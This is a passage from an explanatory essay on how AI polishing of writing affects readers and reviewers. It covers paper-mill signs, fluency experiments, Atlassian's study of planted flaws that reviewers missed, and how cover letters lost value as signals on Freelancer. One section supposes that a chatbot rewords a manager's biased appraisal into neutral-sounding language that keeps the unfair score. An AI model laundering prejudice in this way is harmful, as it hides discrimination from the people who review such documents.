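Chatbots also add signs of their own to a text, such as words they overuse. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) compared retracted and published papers from 2024. At least one of 12 such words appeared in the title or abstract of 15.8% of the retracted papers and 8.1% of the published ones.

The difference is a poor guide to any one paper. There was one retracted paper for about every 940 published papers that contained one of the words, and one for about every 2,000 that contained none. The study treats the difference as a hypothesis to test, since many honest authors use AI to translate their work and publishers retract papers for many reasons.

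These words also become less useful as signs once people know about them. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found that several of them changed in frequency in March and April 2024, just as researchers published lists of them. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that the best-known ones began to decline in preprint abstracts that April. Presumably the more attentive authors dropped them, which would leave the words concentrated in careless work. Other signs remain only when nobody checks the text carefully. Cabanac's 2025 article counts more than 70 papers that contain pasted chatbot text such as "Regenerate Response", which neither the authors nor the reviewers had noticed.

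Some of the newest signs of fraud are in the list of authors. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on AI "ghosts" in the academic record, researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Real people can leave a pattern too. Paper mills sell places on a paper to strangers, so a regular customer ends up with many co-authors who have never worked with one another. Porter and McIntosh searched for early-career researchers who had published more than 20 papers in a year with such unconnected groups, and found 2,056 between 2020 and 2022.

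They then compared this group with 3,739 papers that the Problematic Paper Screener had flagged. About 10% of the flagged papers had an author from the group, and 37% had an author who had published with someone in it. So the results partly overlap, even though one method uses only networks and the other mainly text. Porter and McIntosh note that a match isn't proof of misconduct. But polishing a fake paper's prose doesn't change its author list, or correct the wrong reagents and reused figures that *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* lists among the signs of a paper mill.

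### Prejudice under neutral wording

Suppose a manager writes in an appraisal, "Too emotional for client work, like a lot of women her age. 2 out of 5." A chatbot asked to make this professional might return, "May be better suited to internal roles at this stage. 2 out of 5." The employee still gets the low score and loses the client work, but the personnel department, which would have stopped the first version, has no reason to question the second. The same could happen in a job reference or a police report.

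No study found so far has had AI reword biased references or appraisals and then checked whether reviewers still notice the bias. Indirect evidence makes it plausible that they would notice it less. When Chen and Chen asked Llama-3.1-8B for a more professional message, only 42% of the politeness signal remained, so rewriting would probably remove open contempt from an appraisal. Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on AI wrote more neutral essays. But neither study looked at prejudice, and a model might also soften the judgment or refuse the request.

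Research on recommendation letters gives another kind of indirect evidence. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from letters for applicants to a medical residency program. Language models trained for the task could still identify the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy. Removing subtler cues as well lowered the accuracy by up to 5.5%, but the models still did better than chance.

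Letters that look neutral can still reveal an applicant's gender, and a prejudiced reader can react to that. This doesn't show that their writers were prejudiced, since a letter can reveal gender without treating the applicant unfairly. The evidence also concerns a deliberate attempt to remove gender, which is a different task from polishing.

Much prejudice never appears in the wording. A manager who gives women lower scores but writes the same bland comments about everyone leaves no sign of prejudice in the text for a chatbot to remove. The personnel department could find this bias only by comparing scores across many employees, which would work just as well on polished appraisals. Polishing does the most damage where a reviewer sees one document at a time and relies on its wording to reveal the writer's bias or bad intent.

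### Senders who gain from polishing

Readers also judge people unfairly by their tone, dialect or second-language mistakes, and polishing can protect against that. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) mentions a widespread hope that language models would make academic publishing more equitable. Chen and Chen point out that polishing gives senders some privacy, since a company or an employer could use emotion-reading software against them.

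Evidence for this benefit is limited. The experiment with jobseekers' resumes described earlier showed that writing help can lead to more hires without disappointing employers, but it didn't isolate prejudice against dialects or accents. The amount of protection must also depend on the reader. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), AI reviewers showed no clear preference for native-sounding over non-native English, so a second-language author would have gained little by hiding the difference.

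The same edit can help or hurt the writer, depending on how the reader uses tone. A tenant who has a chatbot soften a furious letter about mold may get a fairer hearing from a housing officer who dislikes angry letters. But if the officer inspects the angriest tenants' flats first, the tenant may wait another month for an inspection.

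## Whether people check polished work less carefully

The housing officer in that example uses tone to decide whose flat to inspect first. Readers may also use the general look of a document to decide how carefully to read it. If so, polishing could do harm even when it removes no sign of a particular fault, because reviewers would check the whole document less carefully.

People might check polished work less carefully for two likely reasons. One is that polished text is easier to read, and people mistake the ease for truth. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and they were running experiments on it long before chatbots were available. The other is that polished text looks finished, so readers assume somebody has already checked it.

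These explanations make different predictions. If ease of reading is the cause, people should read polished text faster as well as trust it more. If the finished look is the cause, they could read it as slowly as unpolished text and still object less, and telling them it is only a draft should make them careful again.

### Whether easy reading makes a claim seem true

*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) explains why ease of reading might affect belief. People find familiar material easier to read than new material, so they take ease as a sign that they have met a claim before. They then infer that other people probably believe it, which makes it seem more likely to be true. This inference goes wrong when the text is easy to read for an irrelevant reason, such as darker ink.

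In the classic test, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen and asked whether each was true. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as if they were guessing, and the clearer ones true more often.

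The effect of color contrast on belief was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be real. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies that varied the contrast between text and background. People read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. A sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements made no difference either. After combining their results with the published ones, they concluded that the effect of color contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

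Repeating a statement has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 70 studies and found that repetition raised belief by about half a standard deviation. The true figure may be lower. The first version of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) covered 108 studies, and a referee warned that its estimates were probably too high because they weren't corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Another referee argued that ease of processing is often a sound guide to truth, since true claims tend to fit with what a reader already knows.

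AI-polished documents share many stock phrases, which might make them feel familiar. But these experiments repeated whole claims, and a familiar phrase probably wouldn't add much credibility to a claim that is new to the reader.

People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants were first trained on statements where the easy-to-read ones tended to be false. They then judged statements they had seen before, which also feel easier to read, as less true than new ones. Someone who has caught errors in several fluent chatbot answers might start to distrust fluent text in the same way. But most reviewers rarely find out so clearly which documents were wrong.

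Some psychologists use a similar term, the "fluency heuristic", for something narrower. Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues use fluency to mean how quickly a person can retrieve something from memory. Someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger, for instance, might pick the one they recall faster, which often works because people hear more about large cities. Evidence for this heuristic has little bearing on how people read polished prose, because it concerns recall.

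### Whether hard-to-read print makes people think

People might be less credulous when print is harder to read. Song and Schwarz asked 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah who took the animals. The instructions warned that some questions might be ill-formed and told the students to write "can't say" for those. Of the 17 students who saw the question in black Arial, 15 (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 (53%) who saw it in a gray script font.

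In a second experiment, 60 students read a question asking what swallowed Joshua in the Bible, though the story is about Jonah. Of the 30 who read it in an easy-to-read font, 14 missed the error, compared with 7 of the 30 who read it in a hard-to-read one.

In both experiments, the students also answered an ordinary question: which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives? The hard font made their answers to this question worse. The table counts "can't say" as correct for the trick questions and "Switzerland" for the ordinary one.

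| | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Moses question | 1 of 17 | 6 of 15 |
| Switzerland question, same students | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 |
| Joshua question | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Switzerland question, same students | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| All answers | 42 of 94 (45%) | 41 of 90 (46%) |

The hard-to-read font made the students doubt their first answer. That helped when the first answer was wrong and hurt when it was right, and overall they did no better, even though half of the questions were tricks. A reviewer whose documents are mostly sound would lose more from this doubt than they gained. In the first experiment, the font didn't lead any students to mistake the Switzerland question for a trick, but more of them wrote "don't know" or named another country.

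These samples are tiny, and a larger test found almost no effect. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which 539 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston were asked the Moses question. Of those who read it in a normal font, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% of those who read it in a hard-to-read font. However, nobody had warned these people about ill-formed questions. Reviewers know there may be faults to find, so their situation is closer to the students', and the Moses result remains unsettled.

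The evidence is much stronger against a related claim, that people think harder when print is hard to read. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 Princeton students three short math puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who saw the puzzles in a clear font solved 1.90 of the three on average, and those who saw them in small, gray italics solved 2.45. The suggested explanation was that people mistook the difficulty of reading the print for difficulty in the problem and therefore thought harder.

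Meyer and colleagues pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in total. The average score was 1.43 in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read one. About 70% of the people came from a single online study, but there was still no effect when each experiment was counted equally. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found significantly higher scores with the hard-to-read font.

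The original result seems to have been luck. It came entirely from one puzzle, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard-to-read font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if half the students given the normal font had solved it, the difference would have been well within the range of chance.

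Defenders of the effect replied that hard print helps only people who can solve the puzzles once they slow down. That would still matter for expert reviewers, but it doesn't seem to be true. Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among Yale students. They also looked at 2,145 people who could solve all three puzzles once warned off the tempting answers. Before the warning, these people had scored 2.46 in the normal font and 2.45 in the hard one.

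Studies of other kinds of reasoning have mostly found no benefit from hard-to-read print either. Alter and colleagues had also reported that it helped people judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. According to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, a large international project found a difference of −0.03 standard deviations in 2018, compared with 0.64 in the original study. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) reports another null result.

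The main exception is framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described in lives saved or lives lost. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) found no reliable effect of hard-to-read print on framing in two studies, but it did reduce the bias in one scenario in a preregistered study of 732 people. People still repeat the popular version of the claim, though most of the evidence for it has not held up. Collins, in *The study that just won't die*, complains of having argued against it for almost ten years and still finding it in the *Harvard Business Review*.

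Hard-to-read print slows people down a little. In the four studies that Meyer and colleagues could time, people took 53 seconds with the hard font and 50 with the normal one. But they didn't give better answers, so there is little reason to expect people to think more carefully about a text just because it is unpleasant to read.

These experiments don't rule out an effect of AI polishing, because they changed only how the text was printed. Readers may know that a gray font is unrelated to the quality of an argument. But polishing removes clumsy and vague sentences, which are sometimes evidence of a weak argument.

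### One proposal with two planted flaws

Atlassian, a company that makes software for office teams, directly tested how AI polish affects reviewers. Its researchers recruited 950 full-time office workers and analyzed the answers of 903 after removing suspicious responses. Each person reviewed a colleague's draft proposal for reducing employees' requests for IT help. The researchers had planted two flaws in it. The proposal described a self-help website but included no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website instead of by the drop in requests.

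Each person received one of three versions at random: a rough draft, an AI-polished draft, or the polished draft with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Polishing made people 22% less likely to flag the missing plan, 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure, and 18% less willing to give feedback.

Atlassian calls the drop in detection significant, but it reports only relative falls, not the rates behind them. If half of the people with the rough draft spotted each flaw, then 39% of those with the polished draft spotted the missing plan and about 43% spotted the wrong measure. With roughly 300 people per version, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 8 percentage points. The first result, a gap of 11 points, would then be fairly solid, but the second, a gap of about 7, would be just small enough to be chance. Higher detection rates would make both results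 solid, and much lower ones would make both doubtful.

People spent 62% more time reviewing the polished draft and read it 31% more slowly, which doesn't fit the idea that polish works by making text easy to read. Atlassian says AI polish fixes grammar but also adds formatting and replaces plain words with business language, so the polished draft may have been harder to read.

However, the polished draft did look more finished. Atlassian reports that 37% of people rated it as highly finalized, 2.5 times the share for the rough draft. People were also 1.7 times as likely to think the author had put a lot of effort into the polished draft. A reader who thinks the author has worked hard on a nearly final document has an obvious reason to hold back criticism.

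The reading times also suggest that the polished draft was longer. If people read 31% fewer words per minute, a text of the same length would have taken them 1.45 times as long (1 / 0.69). They took 1.62 times as long, which implies about 12% more text. If "31% slower" instead means that each word took 31% more time, the polished draft was about 24% longer. Both estimates assume that the 62% increase covers only reading, but it may include time spent writing comments.

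Polishing may well have made the draft longer. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that language models asked to polish a peer review added new content when the prompt included the paper, set a generous word limit and didn't tell them to preserve the content. If the same happened here, people may have missed the flaws partly because they had more text to read. Testing a polished version of the same length as the rough draft would have shown whether length played a part.

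### What the "Early Draft" label changed

With the label, the share of people who saw the polished draft as highly finalized fell from 37% to 21%, and people were again as willing to criticize it as the rough draft. The author didn't lose credit for the work, since 69% of people rated the effort as high with the label and 64% without it.

Atlassian states that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of polish, but it publishes no detection rates for the labeled draft. If people did find the flaws again once they saw the label, the polished text must still have contained enough information to find them, since a label can't restore deleted words. That would be good evidence that the finished look had discouraged people from looking for flaws or mentioning them. However, the explicit request for feedback might have worked just as well without the label.

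Some people may have noticed a flaw without mentioning it. An AI model coded the written answers, so it would presumably have counted that flaw as missed. Silence leaves the proposal's author no better off than inattention does, but it is easier to fix, because the author can ask, "What is missing from this plan?"

Neither flaw was a mistake in the writing. The lack of a plan for getting people to use the website is an omission, so no sentence in the proposal looks wrong. AI reviewers struggle with omissions too. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and all seven that no system caught were omissions. The unpolished draft's roughness can't have pointed to the missing plan. At most, it was a general sign that the author might not have thought everything through.

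Atlassian reports that polish steeply reduced detection among people under 30 and entry-level staff, but made no meaningful difference among managers or people aged 46 and over. It attributes this to experience, which is plausible because someone who has watched several internal websites fail will ask how employees are supposed to find a new one, however well the proposal reads.

But these groups are small. If a third of the participants were 46 or over, about 100 of them read each version, and chance could produce a gap of about 14 points in either direction, enough to hide a drop as large as the one in the whole sample. Many managers are also older, so the two findings may partly reflect the same people.

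This is a company's own study of a single document, and a proposal with different flaws might give a different result. It is still the closest test of the question so far, because it randomized how polished the document was and the researchers knew all the flaws in it.

### When a chatbot produces a document or program

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic looked for a similar pattern in how people use its chatbot, Claude. AI classifiers searched 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviors that Anthropic associates with skilled use, such as checking facts. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The table compares those conversations with the rest.

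| Behavior | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 percentage points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Asking Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Refining the work over several rounds | +9.7 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |

People who wanted an artifact put more effort into telling Claude what to make, but they questioned the result less. They also refined the work more often, so we would expect more checking from them. Across the whole sample, conversations with refining were 5.6 times as likely as those without it to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning, and 4 times as likely to include a remark about missing context.

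Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as finished. It also offers two less worrying explanations. Accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as the design of a web page. People may also check the artifact elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, and the classifiers would not detect these checks.

The data can't separate these explanations, because the study compared people doing different tasks. Someone who asks Claude to build a card game has fewer facts to check than someone who asks about the side effects of a drug, whatever the output looks like. People also seem very likely to check programs elsewhere, since the natural way to test a program is to run it. The differences are only 3 to 5 points, so either explanation could account for all of them.

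*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reaches a similar view from three rounds in which people evaluated answers from several language models. Fluent wording and citations strongly shaped people's judgments and could hide factual errors. Citations make a text look researched without making it easier to read, so their influence fits the finished-look explanation better.

### How experts read AI-edited manuscripts

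Experienced reviewers of scientific papers seem less impressed by polish than the youngest office workers were. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference using 45 published computer science papers. People with relevant expertise played the authors. Each received either a human-written abstract or one an AI model had generated from the paper's content, and edited it for submission. Three other experts then reviewed each edited abstract without seeing what the author had changed, and decided by majority whether to accept it. Their decisions did not depend on whether a human or an AI had written the original abstract.

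This suggests that AI prose doesn't win experts over by itself. But the experiment couldn't show whether AI prose hides faults, because leading conferences had already accepted all 45 papers. Hazra and colleagues chose such papers so that differences in the research wouldn't obscure differences in the writing. The authors had also edited every abstract before the reviewers saw it, which may have made the two kinds more alike.

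The people playing the authors behaved more like Atlassian's office workers. When they didn't know an abstract's source, they made fewer changes to the AI-generated ones, often because they found those more readable. They may have been right to make fewer changes, since a readable abstract needs less editing.

Telling the authors whether a human or AI had written each abstract closed the gap in editing, mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less. It had only a minor effect on how much they edited the AI-generated ones. Telling readers that AI wrote a text may therefore do less to make them careful than telling them the text is unfinished, although editing an abstract is a different task from looking for flaws in a proposal.

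In *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied both AI-paraphrased and AI-generated text. They recruited 17 people who had reviewed papers for leading conferences on human-computer interaction and showed each person six short texts. Some were original abstracts written before ChatGPT. Google's Gemini had produced the others, either by paraphrasing the original abstract into a fixed order, from background to conclusion, or by generating a new one using the paper's introduction and conclusion.

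The reviewers struggled to tell the AI versions from the originals, and their judgments were consistent across versions. They found the AI versions more readable, but often thought them short on research detail and lacking a "human touch". If reviewers can see that a smooth abstract leaves out details, they are still paying attention.

However, the reviewers perceived the paraphrased abstracts as more honest. Rewording an abstract can't make the research behind it more honest, so the wording did influence this judgment. With only 17 reviewers, neither result is firm. The original abstracts also came from some of the most-cited papers on their topics, and nobody had planted an error in them.

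Both studies used abstracts, which contain little that a reviewer could check. A paper's most serious faults are usually in the methods, the data or the step from results to conclusions. Researchers could run an experiment like Atlassian's by planting errors in full manuscripts, polishing half of them and counting how many errors experts found in each half. No one has run this experiment yet. The existing evidence shows that polish has little effect on whether experts like a paper, but it doesn't show whether polish affects which errors they catch.

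### When clearer prose helps a reviewer

Polishing could also help people find faults. A reviewer who has to work out what a sentence means has less attention left to check whether it is true, and a muddled sentence can hide a mistake that the reviewer would notice in a clear one.

There is little direct evidence for this. The closest comes from the ordinary question in Song and Schwarz's experiments. More students answered it correctly in the clear font, but the difference was small in the second experiment and could have been chance. The experiment with jobseekers' resumes also fits, because employers who saw corrected writing were no less satisfied with the people they hired. But those employers were choosing among candidates, not looking for errors in a document.

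Atlassian's polished draft took longer to read than its rough one, so the experiment is evidence against formatting and business language more than against clear prose. The company advises people who want useful feedback to send the unpolished version, partly because colleagues can read it faster. A tool that only corrected the grammar and shortened the sentences might have had a different effect.

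Many referees who read "Samples was heat before measure, control no" would blame the English and move on. A tool that turns this into "We heated the samples before measuring them, but did not heat the controls" makes it plain that any difference between the two groups could be due to the heat. But a tool that gets the meaning wrong might write "We heated the samples and controls before measuring them", and the referee would think the experiment was sound.

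## What happens when most applicants and authors polish

Once most writers polish their work with AI, readers learn that good writing is no longer much evidence of ability. They then stop rewarding it, even in people who wrote every word themselves.

### Why careful writing was evidence of quality

Employers read programmers' cover letters mainly because good programmers tend to write better ones. Suppose 50 people apply for a small programming job, and 10 of them would do it well. Strong applicants see at once what the job needs, so they need only 5 minutes to write a letter that addresses its details, while weak applicants need 20. If every applicant is willing to spend up to 10 minutes to improve their chances, the strong ones write that letter, the weak ones send a form letter, and the employer can pick out the 10 strong applicants without knowing anything about programming.

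Now a tool arrives that writes such a letter in ten seconds:

1. Weak applicants start to use it. When half of them do, the employer gets 30 tailored letters, and the chance that any one of them comes from a strong applicant falls from 100% to 10/30, or 33%.
2. When all of them use it, the chance is 10/50, or 20%, the same as for an applicant picked at random.
3. The employer notices that tailored letters no longer lead to good hires and stops favoring them.
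4. A strong applicant who still writes by hand now gets nothing for those 5 minutes, because the employer can't tell the letter from the tool's.

The form letter was a warning sign, and the tool removed it without making anyone a better programmer. The fourth step depends on readers being unable to spot the tool's work, and they often can't. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a field experiment at a UK university in which AI-written exam answers went almost entirely undetected and scored higher than real students' answers.

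As in Spence's model, the letter is informative only because writing it takes strong applicants less effort than weak ones, so a tool that helped strong applicants more could make letters more informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) show that AI can raise or lower an evaluator's accuracy, depending on how it changes the applications of experts and non-experts. In their experiments in hiring and startup investing, giving applicants ChatGPT lowered accuracy by 4% to 9%.

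### How cover letters lost value on Freelancer

The best evidence from a real market comes from Freelancer, a marketplace for short-term jobs where workers bid a price and attach a short letter. In April 2023 the platform launched a tool that writes the letter from the job post in one click. The tool does more than polish, because it supplies the content as well as the wording.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, checked whether, before ChatGPT, the letters had really been signals that took effort to produce. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and had an AI model score about 1.6 million letters on nine questions. Five questions asked whether the worker had engaged with this particular job, and four asked about general qualities such as clear English. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which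 averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

In that period, the same worker wrote a more tailored letter when they spent longer on it. Among hired workers, those who spent twice as long on the letter were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $150.

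Galdin and Silbert found that employers valued evidence that a worker had engaged with the job, but found no clear sign that employers valued the general qualities. This may explain why the experiment with jobseekers' resumes went so well, since correcting spelling doesn't affect the evidence of engagement. A tool that reads the job post can fake that evidence.

Cui, Dias and Ye, in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked closely at the months around the launch, using 5.8 million bids for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Only workers on certain membership plans had the tool, so the researchers could use a difference-in-differences design:

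effect = (change for workers with the tool) − (change for workers without it)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the time of year, cancels out. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the comparison also relies on the assumption that GPT-4's effect on the two groups had settled by the time the tool launched. Access to the tool made letters more tailored by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it made them more tailored by 1.31. Workers who had sent the most generic letters improved the most. Access may also have increased workers' callbacks (employers opening a private chat) by about 5%, but that estimate didn't hold up under further checks.

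The evidence on how employers responded is weaker because it compares the whole market before and after the launch, so other changes that spring, such as the spread of GPT-4, could explain part of the difference. The link between tailoring and callbacks was 52% weaker after the launch. Before it, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was associated with a callback chance about 0.5 percentage points higher, on a base of roughly 7%. Afterward, the difference was about 0.24 points. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

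Workers who didn't use the tool lost out too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. ChatGPT probably wrote some of the letters in the second group, so employers may have been right to discount those, but they couldn't tell which ones they were. Employers who had hired on the platform before the launch discounted tailoring by about half, and other employers by a little over a quarter. Perhaps the earlier employers noticed the change sooner because they remembered what a good letter used to indicate.

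Employers continued to discount letters. In the spring and summer of 2024, Galdin and Silbert found that a letter one standard deviation better was worth only as much to employers as a $15 lower bid, and better letters no longer predicted five-star work. Letter scores varied more than before, so this isn't a collapse of the kind Chen and Chen describe. Employers could still tell a good letter from a bad one, but the difference no longer showed who had made an effort. Among letters written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

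Effort may still show in ways these scores don't capture. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button. But Cui and colleagues found that when the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with a base rate of 0.44%. Employers may have noticed the human edits, or workers may have edited more when the job suited them.

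As letters lost value, employers relied more on track records. The link between a worker's platform reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger, though the score's link with final offers didn't change detectably. The researchers also found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project, or in the average winning bid.

### A market without the letter

Stable totals can hide a change in who gets the work. Nobody can observe a freelancer's ability directly, so Galdin and Silbert built a model to estimate it. Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest pay they would accept for the job. They choose a price and an amount of effort to put into the letter, so as to get the most from:

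chance of getting the job × (price − cost) − effort

More able workers find effort less burdensome, and a letter's quality depends on effort and luck. Employers see each worker's price, letter and public details such as country and reputation. They use these to estimate the worker's ability, then hire whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

The researchers fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT. The data showed each worker's price and effort, and how the chance of getting the job changed with both. From this, they inferred the ability and cost that would make each worker's choices sensible. Then they simulated the same market without letters.

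| Workers | Change in how often employers hire them |
|---|---|
| Top fifth by ability | −19% |
| Bottom fifth by ability | +14% |
| Top fifth by ability, top fifth by cost | −24% |
| Bottom fifth by ability, top fifth by cost | +39% |

Without letters, employers have little information about ability, because the public facts account for only about 3% of its variation. They choose more by price, and since abler workers tend to charge slightly more, employers end up with weaker workers. They also pay about 5% less, which leaves them about as well off as before. The share of jobs that lead to a hire falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%. The steady hiring totals that Cui and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a large change in who gets hired. However, they also found that winning bids held steady, which doesn't match the 5% fall.

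These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The simulation makes letters worthless, but employers in 2024 still valued them more than half as much as before. It also assumes that the same people apply and that employers don't start setting test tasks or treating a high price as a sign of quality. The model leaves out future benefits, such as the good review a worker might earn by taking a job cheaply, so it estimates that over a quarter of workers would pay to be hired.

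The meaning of "ability" matters most. The researchers infer it from how much effort workers put into letters, so an excellent programmer who hates writing them counts as weak. Because the model is built on the assumption that letters reveal ability, removing them is bound to hurt able workers, as the researchers more or less acknowledge. The simulation adds an estimate of how much, which is the part most sensitive to the assumptions.

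### Complex prose in scientific papers

Journal editors face a similar problem. Clear but complex prose takes care and knowledge to write, so it has been a rough guide to the care behind the research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether it still is. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large archives. The papers covered most of the sciences and dated from January 2018 to June 2024.

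Authors rarely say whether they used AI, so the researchers inferred it from the abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two sets. If a newer abstract's wording was close enough to that of the rewritten set, they counted the paper as AI-assisted.

They measured complexity by reversing a standard score, Flesch Reading Ease:

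reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A chatbot can easily change an abstract's reading ease without changing the science. Replacing "use" with "utilize" ten times in a 200-word abstract adds 20 syllables and lowers reading ease by about 8.5 points.

The researchers used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints posted since 2023. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. This reversal held in all three archives and also appeared with other measures, such as promotional language.

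They then repeated the test on all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. There they could use the scores from about 28,000 referee reports instead of whether a paper was published, and they found the same pattern.

Costly signaling alone wouldn't predict a reversal. If AI makes complex prose easy for everyone to produce, complexity should simply stop indicating quality, as the tailored letter did in the invented example. One possible explanation is that more complex prose in an AI-assisted paper means the AI wrote more of it, and that authors with weak papers have the AI write the most. An editor who knew which papers were AI-assisted could then treat complex prose in them as a warning sign. For an editor who doesn't know, the opposite patterns in AI-assisted and other papers partly cancel out.

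The study can't show that AI caused any of this, because authors chose whether to use it. The detection method uses only abstracts and probably misses authors who edited the AI's text heavily. Publication is a poor measure of quality over such a short period, since a good paper posted in May 2024 had only weeks to get through peer review, though the researchers adjusted for the month of posting and the ICLR scores avoid this problem. Referees may also have recognized AI prose and marked it down, whatever they thought of the research. The data end in June 2024, so they don't cover papers written with today's much stronger models.

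### What one journal's editors saw

More recent evidence comes from *Organization Science*, a management journal that asked a task force to study its own records. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores, from 0% to 100%, how much of the writing looks AI-generated. Submissions had risen by 42% since ChatGPT came out, and by the end of the period most showed some AI writing.

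The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

Abstracts with high AI scores were harder to read on the same Flesch formula. The task force calls this worse writing, while Kusumegi and colleagues call the same change complexity. The AI-written abstracts also contained fewer hedges, which fits the rewriting experiments, where expressions of doubt were also lost.

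Poor readability doesn't explain most of the rejections, because papers with high AI scores did much worse than equally readable papers with lower scores. The task force thinks editors noticed the weak research but didn't recognize the AI writing. That may be true of 2023, but by 2025 many editors must have known the style, and some may have rejected papers because of it.

When the task force compared papers by the same author, the ones with more AI writing did no worse. So papers with heavy AI use may do worse overall mostly because the authors who rely on AI submit weaker papers, rather than because AI writing lowers a paper's chances. The task force says it can't separate these explanations.

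Either way, polished prose didn't get many weak papers past these editors, but they had to spend more time. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60, all of them volunteers. Editors at a journal that can't recruit so many might have to skim.

We can't tell from these records whether light polishing hides faults. Papers with AI scores of 15% to 30%, the closest group to ordinary polishing, did about as well as those with almost no AI writing. We would expect this if the polishing was harmless, but also if it hid a few errors that nobody caught. The journal has no separate count of the errors in each paper.

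### Non-native writers and newcomers

AI seems to have raised output most for researchers who write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues report that scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more preprints after they started using AI, depending on the archive. For scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%. A name is a crude guide to someone's first language, and productive authors may have been quicker to adopt AI, but the gap is large.

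Submitting more papers doesn't necessarily lead to more acceptances. At *Organization Science*, editors rejected papers without review about 32 percentage points more often when all the authors worked in non-English-speaking countries, after allowing for readability and AI use. The reasons may include topic and method as well as language. AI writing didn't narrow the gap, and Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help these authors in review.

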